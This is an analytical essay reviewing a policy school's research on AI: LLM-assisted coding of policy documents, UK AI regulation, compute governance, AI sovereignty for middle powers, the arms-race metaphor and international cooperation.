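The advice to use the assistant by default is less well supported than the advice about responsibility. The researchers who judged the assistant the best compromise had also designed it, and the number of codes is a poor guide to quality. The assistant may have produced 240 more codes than the script because it identified more ideas, or because it split the same ideas more finely. The researchers could have measured accuracy by asking experts to judge a random sample of codes without knowing which method produced them, and by counting how many important passages each method missed.

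One problem with using expert readings as the standard is that experts disagree. In the 2024 paper, Turobov and colleagues counted it as an error when the assistant coded a passage about autonomous systems as "AI Governance", and said "AI Design" would have been better. The passage calls for systems whose decisions people can explain, and for humans to be accountable for their use. The second requirement sounds a lot like governance. If the experts' reading is correct by definition, a model's answer counts as wrong even when it reflects something they overlooked.

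A model's suggestions may also influence the experts who check them. An analyst who sees 713 ready-made codes may accept their general outline and correct only the details. Turobov and Coyle do not discuss this risk in their summary, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) shows how to test for it. In that study, expert coders assigned topics to documents with and without a model's suggestions, and the researchers compared the coders' speed and decisions.

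It is also unclear how far the results apply to other documents. UN papers are public, formal and carefully edited, while responses to a public consultation can be angry, misspelt or off the subject. Sixty-three documents is also a small set. The Stockholm Environment Institute has used AI to extract 81,758 summaries from 2,164 policy documents. It sorts them with classifiers that rely partly on manual validation. At that scale, nobody could check every passage by hand, as the assistant's users were meant to do.

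### What better models change

All the language-model results come from systems that are now old. Current models can read much longer documents and follow instructions more reliably, so two of the assistant's main faults matter less. They can also write the script for an analyst who does not program, which removes much of the assistant's advantage in ease of use. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the original text. The experts' lead in recognising implied meaning may also have narrowed, though only a new comparison could show by how much.

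Turobov and Coyle reply that a better model does not settle who writes the merging rules, whose data rules apply, or who is responsible for the themes in a briefing. They are right, because a department that uses a more capable model on a company's servers must still send its documents there, and the official who relies on the model's analysis is still responsible for it.

Better models may make the choice of themes harder to see. The script handled each document separately and so produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers had to decide how to merge. A current model could read many of the documents together and return nine themes straight away. It would still put autonomous weapons under either security or human rights, but no official would have to decide which.

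## The policy arguments: legislation, computing power, sovereignty and the arms race

The institute's proposals for national AI policy rest more on arguments about markets and politics than on its own data. The earliest dates from 2023, long enough ago to compare some of these arguments with what has happened since.

### A British AI law

In 2023, British politicians were discussing how the country could become a world leader in building foundation models, the general-purpose systems, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build applications. Glenster and Gilbert (2023) advised against this in *Generative AI*, a brief for ai@cam. Ann Kristin Glenster is a technology lawyer at the Minderoo Centre, and Sam Gilbert is a technology entrepreneur affiliated with the institute. They pointed out that one Nvidia chip cost $10,000 and that training a model took thousands of them. The British venture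 capital market was worth $31bn in 2022, against $235bn in the United States. British start-ups usually raise about £1m and seek more once they have customers, which doesn't work for foundation models because most of the cost comes before the first sale.

Glenster and Gilbert wanted the UK to lead in applying other people's models. They suggested tax credits for any business that used generative AI in its existing operations, and prizes for useful ideas from employees. They also wanted ministers to lobby the big cloud companies to install AI chips in Britain, so that bodies such as the NHS could run models without sending data abroad.

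Glenster and Gilbert described two possible outcomes for the companies that did build models. In one, a few would dominate and then raise their prices. In the other, competition and free models from Meta would push prices down and leave little profit. Prices did fall, by about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). But revenue still grew. OpenAI expected $200m for 2023, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $100bn a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Glenster and Gilbert were right about the cost of entry, but they probably underestimated what a country would give up by staying out.

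The legal half of the brief starts from the government's decision to leave AI to existing regulators. Ministers had given them five principles, including fairness and accountability, with no legal duty to apply them. Glenster and Gilbert called these "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". They argued that firms had too little reason to follow voluntary principles, and that the public would distrust AI as a result, which would slow its adoption. They proposed an AI bill, along with laws for particular sectors, that would:

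- write an ethical framework for generative AI into domestic law;
- forbid high-risk uses, for example in critical infrastructure where a failure could endanger people;
- make clear who is liable, and who must do the testing, when a business uses another company's model.

A central AI office would coordinate the regulators and make sure they enforced the rules. A government review had counted more than ten regulators for digital technology alone.

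Glenster and Gilbert didn't say what the ethical framework should contain, so their complaint about the government's principles also applies to their own proposal. Their ban is also stricter than the EU's AI Act, which permits most high-risk uses, including those in critical infrastructure, subject to checks, and prohibits only a short list of practices. Businesses have adopted AI quickly without such a law, which weakens the argument about trust, at least for them.

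Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate on developers of the most powerful AI models, a narrower aim than the brief's, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which amended data protection law but did not settle the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work. The shortage of chips eased somewhat. Microsoft promised in November 2023 to bring more than 20,000 chips to Britain, and a public AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in 2025. The case for tax credits has weakened, because the School's own researchers now think that help with management would do more than blanket subsidies.

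### Regulating chips

Four months after the brief, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published a much longer report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, on a different way to control AI. They argued that governments should regulate the chips that train and run AI models. Coyle is the last of the report's 19 authors and the only one from the institute. The title page lists eight of the others as the main contributors, most of them from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other research groups, so the report is not really the institute's work.

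AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to control:

- Regulators can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- A government can keep chips from someone, since they are physical goods.
- Anyone can count chips and measure what they do.
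- Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses.

What AI can do also depends heavily on compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

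The report explores twelve measures. Some would help governments monitor computing power, for example through an international register of AI chips or a duty on cloud companies to check who their largest customers are. Others would direct computing power towards research in the public interest. The most intrusive would build limits into the hardware, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a very large training run before it could start.

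The authors didn't present any of this as a complete solution. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* summarises the risks they acknowledged, including invasions of privacy and a dangerous concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. They therefore suggested five safeguards, including excluding small-scale computing from the controls and reviewing the controls regularly.

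The best objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, then after three years an equally capable one would take

10²⁶ × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴

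The later model would need about a twentieth as much computing power as the earlier one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ carry systemic risk. The later model would fall below both thresholds with the same abilities. Regulators can lower a threshold, but each reduction covers more companies and makes the rules harder to enforce. Compute controls are therefore better at delaying the spread of a capability than at preventing it.

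President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That May his administration also dropped a rule on exports of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, according to NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank. Controls aimed at China survived, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that a rule of November 2026 extended them to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions, which it says would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes this figure in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. So governments have found chips as easy to withhold as Sastry and colleagues expected, but have mostly withheld them from a rival country.

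### Sovereignty for everyone else

AI depends on a "stack" of energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications, and nearly every country buys some of these layers from abroad. Most countries neither make advanced chips nor build leading models, so others can put pressure on them by restricting access. AI sovereignty therefore depends partly on which foreign suppliers could cut a country off.

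*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief by Montgomery, Lawrence, Coyle and Neff, came out of ai@cam's workshop for the technology department. It criticises British innovation policy for paying for compute and research without getting public bodies to commit to using the results, and industrial strategy for identifying promising sectors without offering them government contracts.

Coyle applied the argument to other "middle powers" in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). By middle powers she means all OECD and middle-income countries except the United States and China. Components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and some have only a few makers. She therefore thinks governments should find out exactly where they are vulnerable and reduce the worst dependencies. She recommends three tools.

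Public procurement is one policy tool. Before buying an AI system, a public body should ask whether the purchase supports domestic suppliers or increases dependence on foreign ones. Coyle gives the example of Vietnam, which backs its largest technology company, FPT, and research on models in local languages, while still working with foreign partners. Britain has since moved a little in this direction, promising in November 2025 to spend up to £100m as a first customer for British AI hardware.

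The second is competition policy. A market with few suppliers is exposed if one of them fails, and dominant companies can keep new ones out. Coyle, who advises both ministers and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), accuses the British government of choosing AI as a growth industry while signalling a retreat from enforcement against the technology giants. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. But that October the CMA used new powers to place Google's search service under special regulation, so the retreat is only partial.

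Finally, Coyle wants governments to support open models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign supplier cannot withdraw a copy that a country already has. Withdrawal is already a real danger. Khalili (2026) writes in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take its newest model off the market.

But the best open models are Chinese, and their makers can stop releasing them. Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, Bloomberg reported. A country that relied on open models would keep the old ones but might fall steadily behind, and it would still need imported chips to run them. Open models also carry risks that Coyle doesn't weigh. Glenster and Gilbert had already noted that people who run their own copy can bypass its safety controls, and that some had used an open image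 generator to make child abuse material.

A more radical objection is that these tools are too small for the changes AI will bring. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* predicts that American companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of world output. A contract for a local software firm would hardly matter in that case. The paper argues that middle powers should use their one advantage, which is that America needs their help to stay ahead of China.

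*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) falls between this position and Coyle's. It argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht suggested that such countries find a role in the industries that advanced AI makes possible. If AI designs new medicines, for example, someone still has to test and manufacture them. Glenster and Gilbert made a similar recommendation in 2023, but Leicht expects much more from AI than they did.

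### Can a metaphor start a race?

Coyle wrote her essay for *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology by AIxGEO, the School's project on AI and geopolitics. The anthology questions the idea that the United States and China are in a contest that only one can win. Its twelve contributors include Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, and John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the project. The School presents the anthology as a challenge to the race narrative, so it gives one side of the debate.

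Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, but she objects that leaders who believe they are in a race to a finish line will act accordingly, even though nobody knows where the line is. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she writes that the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She told Khalili that the metaphor came both from people who sincerely feared what AI could do in the wrong hands and from others who found China a convenient argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example of the lobbying. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

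Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, draws on earlier arms races to argue that domestic pressure can trap states in a competition as much as any real threat from abroad, according to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the Bennett School of Public Policy's news brief on the anthology. The American "missile gap" is a well-known example. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. The idea that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling is older than the anthology. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* credits it to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), who warned that such talk gives companies an excuse to cut corners on safety.

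Whether a belief can create a race depends on what each side would gain by racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

In the most favourable version of Harding's argument, a country that thinks its rival will race with probability p can expect 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, from racing and 4(1 − p) from holding back. Racing is better when p is above one third. An advertisement or a speech that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% would therefore change what the country does. If the rival reasons in the same way, both will race and each will get 2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back.

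Suppose instead that racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 rather than 3, because the winner gains a decisive advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and changing the metaphor makes no difference. So the disagreement is largely about how much the winner gains. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the gain is large, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for the country that does it. If she is right, the first set of numbers is more realistic.

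Niall Ferguson thinks the AI arms race is real. The White House describes its national strategy as achieving "global AI dominance", and Ferguson argues that China has good reason to be afraid. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a security flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ferguson estimates that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China. He fears that Beijing might respond by seizing control of trade with Taiwan, and with it the supply of advanced chips. Rhetoric makes this danger worse, but much of the danger comes from what models like Mythos can do, which would worry China's military even if nobody spoke of an arms race.

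Others doubt the comparison with military races. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez that the contest is an "adoption competition" and that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. That figure excludes most of the money spent on AI, because private companies pay for the leading models. Ferguson expects up to $9 trillion of capital spending on AI over five years.

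Ferguson and Harding both see a need for international rules. Harding prefers the comparison with the Space Race, in which rivals agreed on common rules, while Ferguson wants a version of the nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s. NIPP argues that arms control was never designed for inputs such as energy. Ferguson and Harding differ more on who should write the rules. Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their joint lead to stop the most powerful models from spreading, which would restrict the open models that Coyle wants middle powers to support. Harding proposes a coalition that might include Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths.

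### Cooperation that may already exist

Turobov thinks much of the cooperation has begun. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports on AIxGEO's analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies. Turobov gives the number of bodies as nine but names only eight. The researchers found these bodies converging on similar aims, such as data protection and holding people to account for what algorithms do, although they had expected rivalry to have split the bodies into camps.

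The bodies pursue these aims by different means. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to approve a system before anyone uses it, and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 asks its members to follow shared principles. Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent, because each lets people examine, contest and correct an AI system's decisions. Countries could then recognise one another's rules without making them identical. No single body would be in charge, so the arrangement could continue even if any two members fell out.

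The idea is useful, but Turobov overstates the equivalence. Under an ASEAN-style rule, someone may learn that an AI system turned down their loan but have no way to challenge the decision. Under an APEC-style rule, an official may have approved the system without the applicant ever hearing of it. The convergence is also less independent than Turobov claims, since, according to the essay, the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles. Some of the convergence may come from the choice of broad categories, a problem that also arose when researchers reduced 57 themes to nine.

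None of these bodies controls a company that builds leading models. An agreement on transparency in public services can help citizens a great deal without affecting how fast Anthropic or Alibaba trains its next system. Turobov describes real cooperation, but mostly on matters outside the arms race.

### Superintelligence and catastrophic risk

In July 2026 Coyle dismissed "fanciful notions of superintelligence next year" as actively harmful hype from the AI industry. Many forecasts still don't expect superintelligence in 2027, but the progress of the following months makes "fanciful" look too strong. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Todd found that almost everyone who had made forecasts over the previous 18 months had underestimated progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, changed his mind that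 month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some well-informed people still expect a slower change. In a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance that AI would beat any human expert before 2029. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid technical progress but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it takes effect.

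That is close to Coyle's view. She again compares AI with electricity, and the surveys of firms support her so far. But her argument is about how quickly the economy changes, and AI could become superhuman in research or hacking well before it shows up in the productivity figures. The comparison might also fail if AI takes over some of the reorganising that factory owners once had to do themselves, though nobody has yet shown that it can do this across a whole economy.

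Very little of the School's work deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control. Glenster and Gilbert set the subject aside in 2023 because a government taskforce was already working on it. Coyle's 2026 essay mentions superintelligence only to dismiss the idea that it is imminent. Turobov spends a paragraph on armed groups and criminals who might use AI, and Harding warns that rivalry will make AI less safe, but neither explains how a catastrophe might happen or what would prevent one. The compute report comes closest to doing so, but its main authors work outside the School.

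One can reject the arms race without playing down the danger. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes a warning from Anthropic seriously but rejects it as a reason for more rivalry with Beijing or a stronger position for American companies.
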